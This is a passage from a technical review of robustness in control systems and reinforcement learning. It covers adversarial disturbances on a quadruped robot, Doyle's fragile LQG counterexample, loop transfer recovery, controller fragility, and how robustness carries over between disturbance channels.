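Shi and colleagues also ran four standard tests on the simpler controller: a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions every two seconds, and random impacts lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same force limits, succeeded every time.

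With no falls in 1,000 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that the chance of a fall in such a test is below 0.3%. That is useful if real pushes are random, but it does not rule out a harmful sequence. Because both the tests and the adversary pushed only on the body, the comparison shows the value of searching for the worst disturbance, but not of letting the adversary act through more channels.

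A similar controller was trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood larger attacks than a controller without this training, but a learned adversary with the same force limit could still topple it.

People found it hard to make the robot fall even when they could act through several channels. The researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simpler controller with joysticks. Each had five minutes and could push the robot's body and override its sideways and turning commands. Only three made it fall, and their successful attacks took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned adversary took 1.38 seconds, even though it had no joint readings and could change its attack only five times a second.

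### Repair and renewed attack

Shi and colleagues then retrained the competition controller in simulation. Instead of random disturbances, a robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary, which used all three channels. They kept the chance low because too many attacks make a controller overcautious.

New adversaries failed to topple the robot with the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it quickly lost its balance with the original controller. In simulation on four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by no more than 0.008 m/s.

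This is good evidence that the retraining removed the weakness the first adversary had found, but the researchers acknowledge that other weaknesses may remain. Each run tends to settle on a single kind of attack, and the researchers had to change the adversary's reward to find others, such as making the body hit a front leg or overloading a knee motor. They also never falsified the 208 terrain measurements that the controller uses.

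### Did the channels interact, or only add up?

The combined attacks on the quadruped may have succeeded only because they allowed a larger total disturbance. Opening a second channel left the first one's limit unchanged, so it raised the total available to the adversary. Similarly, a shelf that holds 10 kg can carry either of two 6 kg boxes but not both, and a single 12 kg box would break it too. If each channel at its limit used up 60% of what the robot could withstand, every attack through one channel would fail and every combination would succeed, which is what happened.

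This objection does not apply to the satellite. Suppose the adversary has a total gain error of 0.2 to distribute. If it puts all of the error on one motor, the satellite remains stable, as it would if that motor's gain rose by 20, 2,000 or any other amount. But if the adversary lowers one motor's gain by 0.1 and raises the other's by 0.1, the satellite becomes unstable.

Model errors can interact so strongly because they multiply signals inside the loop, and those signals already carry the effects of the other errors. In a linear system, the effects of outside disturbances can at most add up. If the worst-case gains through two channels are g₁ and g₂, and the square roots of the disturbance energies are at most b₁ and b₂, the square root of the output energy is at most g₁b₁ + g₂b₂. If the two channels share one energy budget, the worst-case gain with both open is at most √(g₁² + g₂²), which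 is never more than 41% above the larger of the two gains, and in the two-state example the gain with both open equaled the larger one.

A walking robot isn't linear, because its feet slip and leave the ground, so disturbances in different channels may interact more strongly than in a linear system. Researchers could test this by measuring how large a disturbance in each channel must be to topple the robot on its own, then expressing each part of a combined attack that topples it as a fraction of that amount. If the fractions added up to less than 1, the combined effect would be greater than the sum of the separate effects. For the quadruped, we know only that the critical orientation error is between 2 and 3 degrees when the command attack is included. Shi and colleagues don't report the error without the command attack.

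For safety, it often doesn't matter whether the disturbances interact or only add up. An orientation estimate doesn't become more accurate because an operator suddenly changes direction. If all the disturbances can reach their limits at the same time, the robot has to survive them together. The budget objection is more important when the extremes rarely coincide. We can't tell from the limits on each channel how often a push, a wrong reading and a sudden command will arrive in the most harmful order.

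### When the search fails

The evidence that the adversary needed several channels is three unsuccessful searches, one for each channel. A learned adversary can fail because it learned badly, so one channel could still have been enough.

Another result from Shi and colleagues shows how a search can miss a weakness. When they rewarded an adversary for reducing the controller's own reward, as Pinto and colleagues had done, it made the robot walk badly but failed to topple it. An adversary rewarded for causing falls toppled the robot after 240 rounds of training. For the satellite, by contrast, the algebra covers every positive gain of a single motor, so the result does not depend on a search that could have missed something.

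One channel can be enough under other conditions. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attack on state readings alone made a simulated ANYmal collapse after about 1.5 seconds and another four-legged robot, Aliengo, lose its balance within 2 seconds. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the controllers and limits were different, but it does show that one controller's resistance to single-channel attacks doesn't mean others will resist them.

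### Later tests of combined disturbances

Researchers have cited the quadruped experiment more often than they have repeated it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, uses it to argue that attackers could time small disturbances to when a robot shifts its weight, but adds no new test. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses related attacks to train humanoids.

In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) simulated games in which several pursuers chase prey while an adversary alters what the pursuers observe, what they do, or both. The combined attack did as much damage as either separate attack with a smaller budget. But the separate attacks were just the two halves of the combined one, and stronger single-channel attacks are known. The budgets are also hard to compare, because the limits apply to each number separately, and a pursuer's observation contains 16 or 30 numbers while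 its action contains two.

Tests with robot arms give better evidence of combined effects, though the changes were random instead of chosen by an adversary. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Moving the camera alone reduced its success rate from 97.1% to 59.7%, and adding noise to the images alone reduced it to 76.7%. If the two changes acted independently, each would remove the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, and the success rate with both would be about 47%.

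Fei and colleagues made this comparison for pairs drawn from six types of change, with 2,000 trials per condition. The model consistently did worse on the pairs than independence predicts, so a designer who tested each change separately and multiplied the success rates would overestimate how well it copes with both. The effects of the two changes could still simply be adding up. A shelf that holds each of two boxes every time can break under both, even though multiplying the two success rates predicts that it will hold them.

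Training on several kinds of disturbance can help a model handle them in combination. *RobustVLA* (2025) uses 17 disturbances that affect a robot model's actions, instructions, surroundings or observations. During training, an algorithm keeps searching for the most harmful one. The resulting model gained 10.4% over the baseline under mixed disturbances.

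## Does the assumed noise channel change the controller?

Shi and colleagues' controllers were trained, so it is hard to trace their weaknesses to one assumption about disturbances. In a plant with two states, a designer can change only where the noise enters and calculate the new controller by hand. The standard example is the LQG regulator, which assumes random noise rather than an adversary. Moving the noise changes this controller, sometimes enough to determine whether a 1% error makes the loop unstable.

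### How an LQG regulator works

LQG stands for linear-quadratic-Gaussian: a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. Sensors rarely measure every state, so the regulator has two parts. The first is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the plant's model and keeps correcting it with the measurement y:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − Cx̂)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, and Cx̂ is the measurement the model predicts. The correction gains K depend on the assumed noise. Process noise disturbs the plant, and sensor noise disturbs the measurement. The more process noise the designer assumes relative to sensor noise, the more the filter relies on the measurement.

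The second part is a feedback law u = −Fx̂, which minimizes the average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The designer can calculate the two parts separately, and together they are optimal for the assumed noise. The noise model therefore affects K but not F.

The Kalman filter flew on the Apollo spacecraft, but Noll's *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* recounts some spectacular failures of LQG control in the 1970s. In a 1975 simulation of rough sea, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly.

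These failures were a surprise because the feedback law has excellent margins when sensors measure every state. For a single input, the optimal law keeps |1 + L| at least 1 at every frequency, where L is the loop's frequency response. Multiplying the gain by α brings the loop to the edge of instability only if αL = −1 at some frequency, which would make 1 + L equal to 1 − 1/α. This can't happen for any α above one half, because 1 − 1/α then has magnitude less than 1. The gain can therefore fall to half its value or rise without limit. A similar argument gives a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

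Flight control still uses this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on it for an aircraft's ailerons and rudder because it holds at every flight condition a production design must cover.

### A loop that fails at 1%

In 1978, four years before he published the structured singular value, Doyle showed by a counterexample that the guarantee disappears once a Kalman filter is in the loop. His plant has the transfer function 1/(s − 1)²:

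dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

The same process noise w enters both states equally, so the disturbance matrix is the column (1, 1). Its intensity is σ, here a single number, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal feedback law is

u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

and the filter corrects both estimates by the same amount,

d(y − x̂₁), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

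Now suppose the motor multiplies its command by m, while the filter's model still has a gain of 1. The last two coefficients of the loop's characteristic polynomial are d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df. Both must be positive, so m has to lie between

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) and 1 + 1/(df)

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, and the limits are 0.92 and 1.01. The remaining stability conditions raise the lower limit to 0.93 but don't change the upper one. If the motor is just over 1% stronger than the model, the loop is unstable.

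At m = 1.01, the loop can settle away from zero. Let the true state be (−10.1, 10.1) and the estimate (−10, 11). The controller commands −10 × (−10 + 11) = −10, and the motor delivers −10.1, which exactly balances x₂. x₁ also stays constant because x₁ + x₂ is zero. The filter's model predicts that both estimates will rise at a rate of 1, but the correction, 10 × (−10.1 + 10) = −1, cancels this. The state and the estimate therefore both stay constant. With a slightly higher gain, the deviation grows.

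If sensors measured both states, the feedback law u = −10(x₁ + x₂) would give the characteristic polynomial s² + (10m − 2)s + 1, and the loop would be stable for every m above 0.2. The feedback law alone therefore does not cause the problem.

Testing stability margins at the wrong point in the loop would miss the controller's sensitivity to gain errors at the plant's input. Oranc and Phillips, in *Improving Stability Margins in Discrete-Time LQG Controllers*, distinguish the loop at the plant's input from the loop at a point inside the controller. A gain change at the inner point reaches both the filter and the plant, and the margins there are the same as with full measurement. In Doyle's example, a motor with a gain of 1.01 would therefore do no harm if the filter received a measurement of the torque the motor actually delivered.

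### Moving the noise

Sigurd Skogestad, a control engineer at NTNU, discussed the example in a note to Doyle. LQG control, repackaged as model predictive control, is now used almost everywhere, and Skogestad wondered why engineers hear so little about its robustness problems. He thought the most unusual feature of the example was probably the noise direction (1, 1). Designers normally assume either noise at the plant's input, which here directly affects only x₂, or independent noise in each state.

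Skogestad calculated the margins for q = 1 with the noise in both places:

| Controller | Noise intensity σ | Lowest stable gain | Highest stable gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, noise in both states equally | 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9.0° |
| LQG, noise in both states equally | 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 | 18.4° |
| LQG, noise at the input | 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9.2° |
| LQG, noise at the input | 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51.1° |
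| LQG, noise at the input | 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61.4° |
| Both states measured, no filter | – | 0.47 | No limit | 61.8° |

At an intensity of 1, moving the noise makes hardly any difference, but the two designs differ more as the assumed noise gets stronger. The margins approach those of full measurement when the noise is at the input, while the upper limit shrinks toward 1 with Doyle's noise. No choice of q and σ raises that limit above 1.0625, which Skogestad considers totally unacceptable in practice.

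The plant isn't especially hard to control. Skogestad also tried a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the error, its sum over time and its rate of change. He tuned it with his own rules and no noise model. The loop stayed stable at any gain above 0.33 and had a phase margin of 46 degrees, but it could tolerate a delay of only 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for Doyle's controller.

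The effect of the channel is easier to see at q = σ = 60, where the feedback law stays at f = 10 and only the filter changes. The stable ranges below come from the same kind of calculation as Doyle's. The last column gives the upper limit that the loop approaches as the assumed noise grows.

| Where the assumed noise enters | Stable gains at σ = 60 | Upper limit with very strong noise |
|---|---|---|
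| Both states, same signal | 0.93 to 1.01 | 1.00 |
| x₁ only | 0.77 to 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Both states, independent signals | 0.73 to 1.10 | 1.14 |
| x₂ only (the plant's input) | 0.69 to 1.13 | None |

A gain error acts like an extra input of (m − 1)u, which pushes only x₂. Doyle's noise always pushes both states by the same amount, so it cannot reproduce the gain error, whose direction lies outside the range of the disturbance matrix.

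The range has to include that direction, but the noise at the input also has to be strong compared with the noise elsewhere. Independent noise in both states covers every direction, yet the upper limit never exceeds 1.14.

The reason is that a constant disturbance w in Doyle's plant has no lasting effect on the measured state, since the equations balance at x₂ = −w and x₁ = 0. A filter designed for this noise therefore treats a slow mismatch between measurement and prediction, which is the kind a gain error produces, as sensor noise and corrects it very slowly. At σ = 60, one part of the estimation error has a time constant of about 8 seconds, and assuming more noise makes it longer. By contrast, a constant disturbance at the input shifts x₁, and the filter designed for that noise corrects its errors with a time constant of about half a second.

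In the terms of the earlier two-state example, this is bias and not just understatement, since the assumed channel has changed the design itself.

### Adding noise that isn't there

Doyle ended his 1978 note with the idea of designing the filter for fictitious noise. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned this into a procedure now called loop transfer recovery. The designer first chooses a feedback law with good margins under full measurement, then designs the filter as if extra noise entered at the plant's input, on top of the real process noise. As the designer increases the intensity of this extra noise, the loop's response approaches its response with full measurement, and the margins at the input return.

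In *Optimal Linear Control*, a 1979 report to the US Office of Naval Research, Harvey, Safonov and colleagues describe the choice of intensity as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the state estimate. Doyle's plant shows how steep the trade-off can be. The real noise still enters both states equally with σ = 60, but the filter is designed as if there were extra noise in x₂. The cost in the table is the long-run average of 60(x₁ + x₂)² + u² under the real noise, with an accurate motor, relative to the optimal controller.

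| Intensity of the fictitious noise | Highest stable gain | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.55 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.11 | 173 |

Most of the extra cost comes from sensor noise. A filter designed for large disturbances follows the measurement closely, including its noise, and the controller passes this noise on to the motor.

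Few designers would go as far as the bottom row of this table. Mahinzaeim and Mehran (2025) point out in *An Approach to the LQG/LTR Design Problem with Specifications* that full recovery would also recover the unlimited gain margin, which no real system can maintain because of noise. Practitioners usually settle for partial recovery, which sacrifices some low-frequency performance. Oranc and Phillips add that recovery extends high loop gain to higher frequencies, where it may excite vibrations that the model leaves out.

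One attempt to avoid the loss of accuracy kept the optimal filter and replaced the constant feedback gains with a dynamic compensator. On many of the systems that needed improvement, the compensator was itself unstable and required extremely large gains.

Full recovery also requires that the plant have no unstable zeros. A plant with an unstable zero often moves the wrong way first, like an aircraft that sinks briefly before it climbs. In the limit, the recovered controller contains an inverse of the plant, which cancels the plant's response and replaces it with the desired one. The inverse of a plant with an unstable zero is unstable, so the cancellation fails. Recovery works on Doyle's plant because it has no zeros, although it has unstable poles. *Loop Transfer Recovery*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes, says that the procedure can still help when the plant has unstable zeros, but that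 it can't reproduce the desired loop.

Finally, assuming noise at the plant's input recovers the margins for errors at the input, such as a motor that is stronger than modeled. In a plant with several inputs and outputs, these margins guarantee little protection against sensor errors. The designer therefore has to know, or guess, whether the model is less accurate at the input or the output.

### The cost weights can do the same

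Doyle's example depends on the cost as well as the noise direction. The cost penalizes the sum x₁ + x₂, so it does not penalize deviations in which the two states cancel, such as the stuck state (−10.1, 10.1).

If the designer keeps Doyle's noise at σ = 60 but puts the weight of 60 on x₁² instead of (x₁ + x₂)², the range of stable gains grows from 0.93–1.01 to 0.69–1.13. Moving the noise to the input produced the same range, because the equations for the filter and the feedback law mirror each other. As the weight on x₁ rises further, the range widens and its upper end grows without limit.

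This mirror image is the version of recovery in the MIT notes. It starts from a Kalman filter with good margins at the plant's output and makes the penalty on control effort very small. A designer can therefore repair this loop without changing the noise model, so the 1% limit comes from the two choices together, not from the noise channel alone.

Larger weights can make a loop less robust. In Doyle's original problem, increasing either q or σ eventually brings the upper gain limit down to 1, although engineers at the time often increased both in the hope of making a loop less sensitive. Skogestad found that, even with both states measured, raising q from 1 to 1,000 cut the tolerable delay from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds, although it also lowered the smallest stable gain from 0.47 to 0.06. With several inputs, an unsuitable weight matrix R can leave a regulator with almost no gain margin even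 when it measures every state.

### If the noise model is true

In defense of LQG, Doyle's controller achieves the lowest possible average cost, as designed, if the noise really enters both states equally and the motor is accurate. The next table gives the average cost for the two filters designed at σ = 60, each under both kinds of real noise.

| Filter designed for | Real noise in both states equally | Real noise at the input |
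|---|---|---|
| Noise in both states equally | 8,000 | 41,600 |
| Noise at the input | 15,900 | 9,300 |

Each filter is optimal for the noise it assumes. If the disturbance is known to enter both states together, the filter with the better margins gives about twice the LQG cost of Doyle's filter. If the designer is wrong about the noise, Doyle's filter gives 4.5 times the LQG cost of the right one. The MIT notes accept the defence in part, stating that a direct LQG design may work well if the designer knows the properties of the noise.

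But knowing the noise well doesn't make the plant's model accurate. LIGO, the US gravitational-wave observatory, uses more than 300 controllers in each detector to hold the instrument steady, and the noise they inject limits its sensitivity at low frequencies. Its engineers regularly measure the noise. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, used LQG to calculate the lowest noise that an alignment controller could achieve. But such optimal solutions are so close to instability that a small change in the instrument can make them unstable. To get acceptable gain and phase margins, MacMillan and McCuller had to add an H-infinity requirement to the design.

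Noll similarly proposes using the noise model only to describe noise and covering errors in the plant with a separate robustness requirement. The designer first uses recovery to find out how much robustness is attainable, then discards the fictitious noise and looks for the equally robust controller that performs best under the real noise. In Noll's example, this controller performs much better than the recovered one. However, the designer can no longer calculate the filter and the feedback law separately and needs specialized optimization software.

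### More noise is not a stronger adversary

In the game between controller and adversary, a larger budget makes the controller more cautious. A larger noise intensity in LQG need not have the same effect, because the noise is a statistical assumption. It isn't chosen in response to the controller to exploit its weak point, and the design minimizes the average cost over all the noise that might occur. Hansen and Sargent's adversary also could not have reproduced the effect of the gain error in Doyle's plant by acting through the process noise, since it would have had to push both states equally.

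Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a version of Doyle's plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds and much larger values of q and σ. The LQG controller was stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They then used a simple reinforcement-learning method to search for a controller, improving its settings step by step from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated each candidate's average cost exactly from the plant's equations instead of estimating it from many simulated runs, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The best candidate had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and was stable for gains between 0.963 and 1.011. So the learned controller was nearly as fragile as the LQG controller, and its slight extra tolerance came from not quite reaching the optimum.

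Increasing the process noise during training makes the margins smaller on this plant, as Doyle's formula predicts. Venkataraman and Seiler explain that process noise enters the loop from outside, while a model error changes the loop itself.

Their own remedy was to multiply the controller's commands by a random factor during training, for example between 0.8 and 1.2. They tried variations of up to 40%, with 20 training runs at each level. Wider variation gave larger margins and higher costs. The same method worked on a simplified flexible aircraft, whose LQG controller had a margin of only about 1% for simultaneous changes in gain and phase. That example answers the doubt Skogestad raised in his note about whether such fragile designs ever occur in stable plants with no unstable zeros.

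The random factor enters at the plant's input, as the fictitious noise does in loop transfer recovery. Unlike that noise, it grows with the command, as a real gain error would. The designer still has to choose where the factor enters. For a plant with several inputs, Venkataraman and Seiler suggest an independent factor for each input, with its own range.

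## Does robustness carry over to channels left out of the model?

Venkataraman and Seiler's random factor represents an error in the motor. The controller can have errors too, because engineers round its coefficients or build it from electronic parts accurate only to a few percent. Most robust design methods treat the controller as exact, so its coefficients are an omitted channel.

### Errors in the controller itself

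In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997), Keel and Bhattacharyya calculated how much error control loops could tolerate in the coefficients of controllers designed by standard optimal and robust methods. In some cases, a change of less than one part in a million seemed enough to cause instability. They called such controllers fragile.

Keel and Bhattacharyya's first example is a controller for the plant (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2), designed to keep the loop stable when the plant's gain rises. The gain can rise by a factor of 3.5, but by their measure the controller tolerates errors of only 0.000021% in its own coefficients. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, point out that the loop also fails if the plant's gain falls by 0.08%. So the controller was robust only to increases in gain, not to plant errors in general.

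Mäkilä argued that the problem described in the 1997 paper was well known, that the paper's examples were badly chosen, and that either a different optimization goal or a different implementation would fix the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya disputed every point in their reply, which appeared with his objections in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998).

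The first example supports Mäkilä on the optimization goal. A single linear controller can stabilize this plant only over a range of gains whose top is less than four times its bottom, and optimizing for that goal put almost all of the range above the plant's actual gain. Mäkilä later found that Keel and Bhattacharyya had also miscalculated the controller. The corrected version stabilizes the plant for gains from 0.9965 to 3.5. Multiplying its output by 1.87 would shift that range to 0.53 to 1.88. Moreira and Basilio used a goal that guards against changes in both directions and got a much simpler controller, which tolerates gains from 0.75 to 1.50 and errors of 14.2% in every coefficient.

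The implementation matters because the roots of a high-degree polynomial can be very sensitive to its coefficients. The six roots of (s + 1)⁶ all lie at −1. If an engineer multiplies the polynomial out and stores its constant term as 0.999999 instead of 1, each root moves by 0.1. If the controller instead consists of six blocks in series, each with the factor s + 1, the same error in one block moves one root by 0.000001.

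Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure also exaggerated the danger. It divides the size of the smallest destabilizing change by the size of the coefficient vector. In their magnetic suspension example, the coefficients range from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷, and the smallest destabilizing change is about 1,180, which gives a tolerance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. But Moreira and Basilio found that nearly all of this change falls on the smallest coefficient, reducing it by 80%. If every coefficient may change by the same percentage, the loop tolerates changes of up to 6.58%.

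The two calculations limit the adversary differently. In the first, all the coefficients share one absolute limit, so the adversary can change the smallest coefficient by an amount that would be negligible for the largest. In the second, each coefficient's limit is proportional to its size.

With proportional limits, the tolerances in five of the original examples range from 0.04% to 11%. The highest is for a controller that Keel and Bhattacharyya picked arbitrarily for comparison, though it turned out to be close to optimal for another robustness goal. The 6.58% tolerance in one example is ample for a digital controller, which stores its coefficients to many digits, but the 0.98% tolerance in another could cause trouble in a circuit built from parts accurate to 1%.

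*The robustness of H-infinity control* (Marques, 1999) tested this on a real robot arm. The 1997 measure classed the arm's controller as fragile, but a version with its coefficients perturbed by 200% still stabilized the arm. One perturbed version doesn't cover every error of that size, but it does show that a low score on this measure is a poor predictor of failure.

Robustness to plant errors doesn't guarantee robustness to errors in the controller, but most of these controllers were far more robust to controller errors than the 1997 paper suggested.

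### One adversary or several

With learned controllers, researchers can train against one kind of disturbance and test with another. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, used an adversary that acts only through the robot's motors. The controller's commands lie between −1 and 1, and the adversary can add or subtract up to 0.25. The tests varied mass and friction, which the adversary couldn't change. The training and test disturbances aren't comparable in size, since a command error of 0.25 has no obvious equivalent in friction.

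Training against an adversary that only alters commands can fail for two reasons. Altered commands can't reproduce every error in the robot's dynamics. The controller may also learn to counter one particular adversary rather than every change an adversary could make to the commands.

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back against it, and may lose its balance when the wind stops. Random gusts don't solve this, because the robot learns that they cancel out on average. It needs to train with a strong, lasting wind that could come from either side.

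For example, suppose the wind w is either 1 or −1, the robot applies a constant correction c, and the loss is (w + c)². Against a fixed wind of 1, the best correction is −1, which gives a loss of 0, but the loss rises to 4 if the wind then reverses. If the adversary instead picks a direction at random at the start of each run, the best correction is 0, and the loss is 1 in either wind. Training against a fixed wind never leads to this cautious solution, because the robot can always cancel that wind. Shi and colleagues' quadruped stayed weak on one side because its first adversary wasn't allowed to push that way, whereas the adversary here is allowed to reverse the wind but never does so during training.

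The remedy was to train several adversaries from different random starting points and pick one at random for each run. If the controller learns to cancel one adversary, another can increase its reward by pushing in a different direction.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues tested controllers against adversaries from other training runs that had the same channel and budget. A controller trained against one adversary did well against its own but very badly against the others. Controllers trained against three adversaries held up against all of them. Those adversaries might have been weaker, so the tests with changed friction also matter.

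The experiments used three simulated robots, with ten random starts per method. The researchers chose the training settings on one range of masses and frictions, then ran eight held-out tests in which some parts of the robot or its surroundings had high friction and the rest had low friction. The table gives the average scores on these tests.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
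| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

All the adversaries used the same channel, so the channel can't explain the gain from using three adversaries instead of one, which is large on the hopper, moderate on the half-cheetah and negligible on Ant. The researchers never changed the channel while keeping the number of adversaries fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much restricting the adversaries to motor commands hurt the results. They suspect that the channel matters, and that Pinto and colleagues got better results from a single adversary because they had chosen its points of attack carefully.

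The last row shows that including the right channel in training doesn't always make a controller robust. The half-cheetah trained on random mass and friction did worst of all, because its controller had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of everything else. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, this method became the most robust.

### A slippery foot and a sticky one

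Adversaries raised the hopper's average score, but the gain came almost entirely from five of the eight tests. In those five, the score was about 420 without an adversary, 1,170 with one and 2,200 with three. In the other three tests, the corresponding scores were about 560, 500 and 600. Training on random mass and friction gave about 1,700 in those three tests, so a good solution existed.

The outcome seems to depend on the foot's friction. In six of the eight tests, adversaries helped when the foot had low friction and hardly helped when it had high friction. The other two show the reverse, but the paper lists their results in the opposite order from the rest, so their labels may be swapped. If so, the pattern holds in all eight, and training on command errors carried over to a slippery foot but not to a sticky one, even though both are friction errors.

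### Training on one channel and testing on another

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) disturbed a simulated pole on a cart through three channels. They added to the force on the cart (the action), altered the four sensor readings (the observation), or tapped the pole (the dynamics). Each disturbance was white noise, a lasting step, a short pulse or one of two repeating waves. They trained two controllers with PPO and SAC, widely used learning algorithms with no special protection against disturbances, and two others with Pinto and colleagues' method and with adversary populations.

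All four controllers coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics, and the adversarial methods had no consistent advantage. But the ranking of the channels depends on the disturbance sizes tested, which were in newtons for the forces and in meters, radians and their rates for the observations. Even the two forces aren't equivalent, because only the force on the cart is a matched disturbance.

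A supplementary experiment comes closer to measuring transfer. Pinto and colleagues' method trained one controller on taps, and the population method trained another on errors in the cart's force. Glossop and colleagues then tested both controllers on each disturbance and on a cart-pole with changed physical parameters. The table shows the position and angle errors at the strongest training setting; lower errors are better.

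| Test | Ordinary training (PPO) | Trained on taps | Trained on the cart's force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Noise in the cart's force | 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.1 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Parameters 1.5 times as large | 17.6 | 6.3 | 17.4 |

Training on taps carried over to changed parameters, consistent with Pinto and colleagues' mass and friction tests of force-trained robots. But the controller also balanced badly under normal conditions, and the benefit disappeared when the training taps were weak. Training on the cart's force carried over to neither taps nor parameters. It didn't help against noise in the cart's force either, because the ordinary controller already handled that well. Neither adversarial method did noticeably better than PPO against false sensor readings. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so only the large differences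 are informative.

Random physical parameters did better than either. When the researchers varied the pole's length and the masses of the pole and cart over a wide range, the error from taps fell from 20.6 to 1.5. The 20.6 for ordinary training is close to the 20.1 in the table, which suggests that the taps were about the same size. If so, random parameters protected the controller against taps better than training on taps did. The error under simultaneous sensor and action noise fell from 2.5 to 0.3, although the first figure varied by about 6 between runs. On a harder task, flying a quadrotor in a circle, random parameters had no clear advantage.

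Adding plain white noise to the tested channel during training rarely helped. When the noise was in the sensor readings, the controllers hardly learned to balance.

### Which channel does more harm?

In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) expressed each disturbance as a percentage to try to put observations and actions on a common scale. They attacked five learning algorithms on five simulated robots, with six random starts for each combination. None of the controllers had trained with disturbances, so the study compares the harm done through each channel but doesn't test whether robustness in one carries over to another.

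Which channel did more harm depended on the budget. Up to about 50%, false observations generally did at least as much harm as altered actions. In the half-cheetah, observation attacks did most of their damage within the first 10%. Beyond 50%, the harm from observations leveled off, while the harm from actions kept growing. Percentages make the budgets easier to compare, but a 10% error in a joint angle may be much more or less likely than a 10% error in a motor command.

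Some disturbances even helped. On Ant, changing each command in the direction opposite to its sign raised the reward for most algorithms, probably because the controllers weren't optimal to begin with.

Robustness to simple disturbances also didn't guarantee robustness to well-chosen ones in the same channel. SAC was one of the two most robust algorithms when Liu and colleagues added simple disturbances to its observations or actions. But small changes to its actions did severe damage when the researchers chose them using SAC's own estimates of future reward.

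*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general test bed, with over 60 tasks in which a user can disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment, separately or together. In one experiment, a half-cheetah trained with PPO without disturbances scored 5,751. The table shows its scores with random noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise in the observations | Noise in the actions |
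|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

The equal standard deviations are misleading because the half-cheetah has 17 sensor readings, including angles in radians and several kinds of speed, but only six motor commands, each between −1 and 1. A fairer comparison could size each disturbance by how much it harms an ordinary controller. By that standard, noise of 0.15 in the actions, which cuts the reward by 47%, is a much smaller disturbance than noise of 0.1 in the observations, which cuts it by 84%.

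The software lets researchers train on one channel and test on another, but Gu and colleagues' experiments mostly use the same disturbance in training and testing, or add it only in testing. They also compared three robust learning methods on a robot arm while varying the position or color of the door or object it handled. A method designed for such changes did better than one designed for false observations. However, all three were trained with these changes, so the comparison doesn't measure carry-over either.

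A controller that scores higher in an omitted channel hasn't necessarily learned to resist disturbances, because disturbances may improve training in general. In tests by Gu and colleagues, controllers trained with noise in their rewards and then run without any disturbance scored 6,812 and 6,351, compared with 5,751 for ordinary training. The team typically used three to five random starts, so the difference may be partly luck.

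### Actions alone, or the environment alone

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* gives the clearest comparison of effect sizes, but its main experiments do not test whether robustness carries over to other channels. They disturb only the actions in both training and testing, with the same kind of limit. The method estimates how much reward the worst permitted disturbance would remove and trains the controller to reduce that loss. Against the strongest attack, the hopper's score rose from 1,473 to 2,575 and the walker's from 1,319 to 1,936. The method did not lower either robot's score in tests without an attack.

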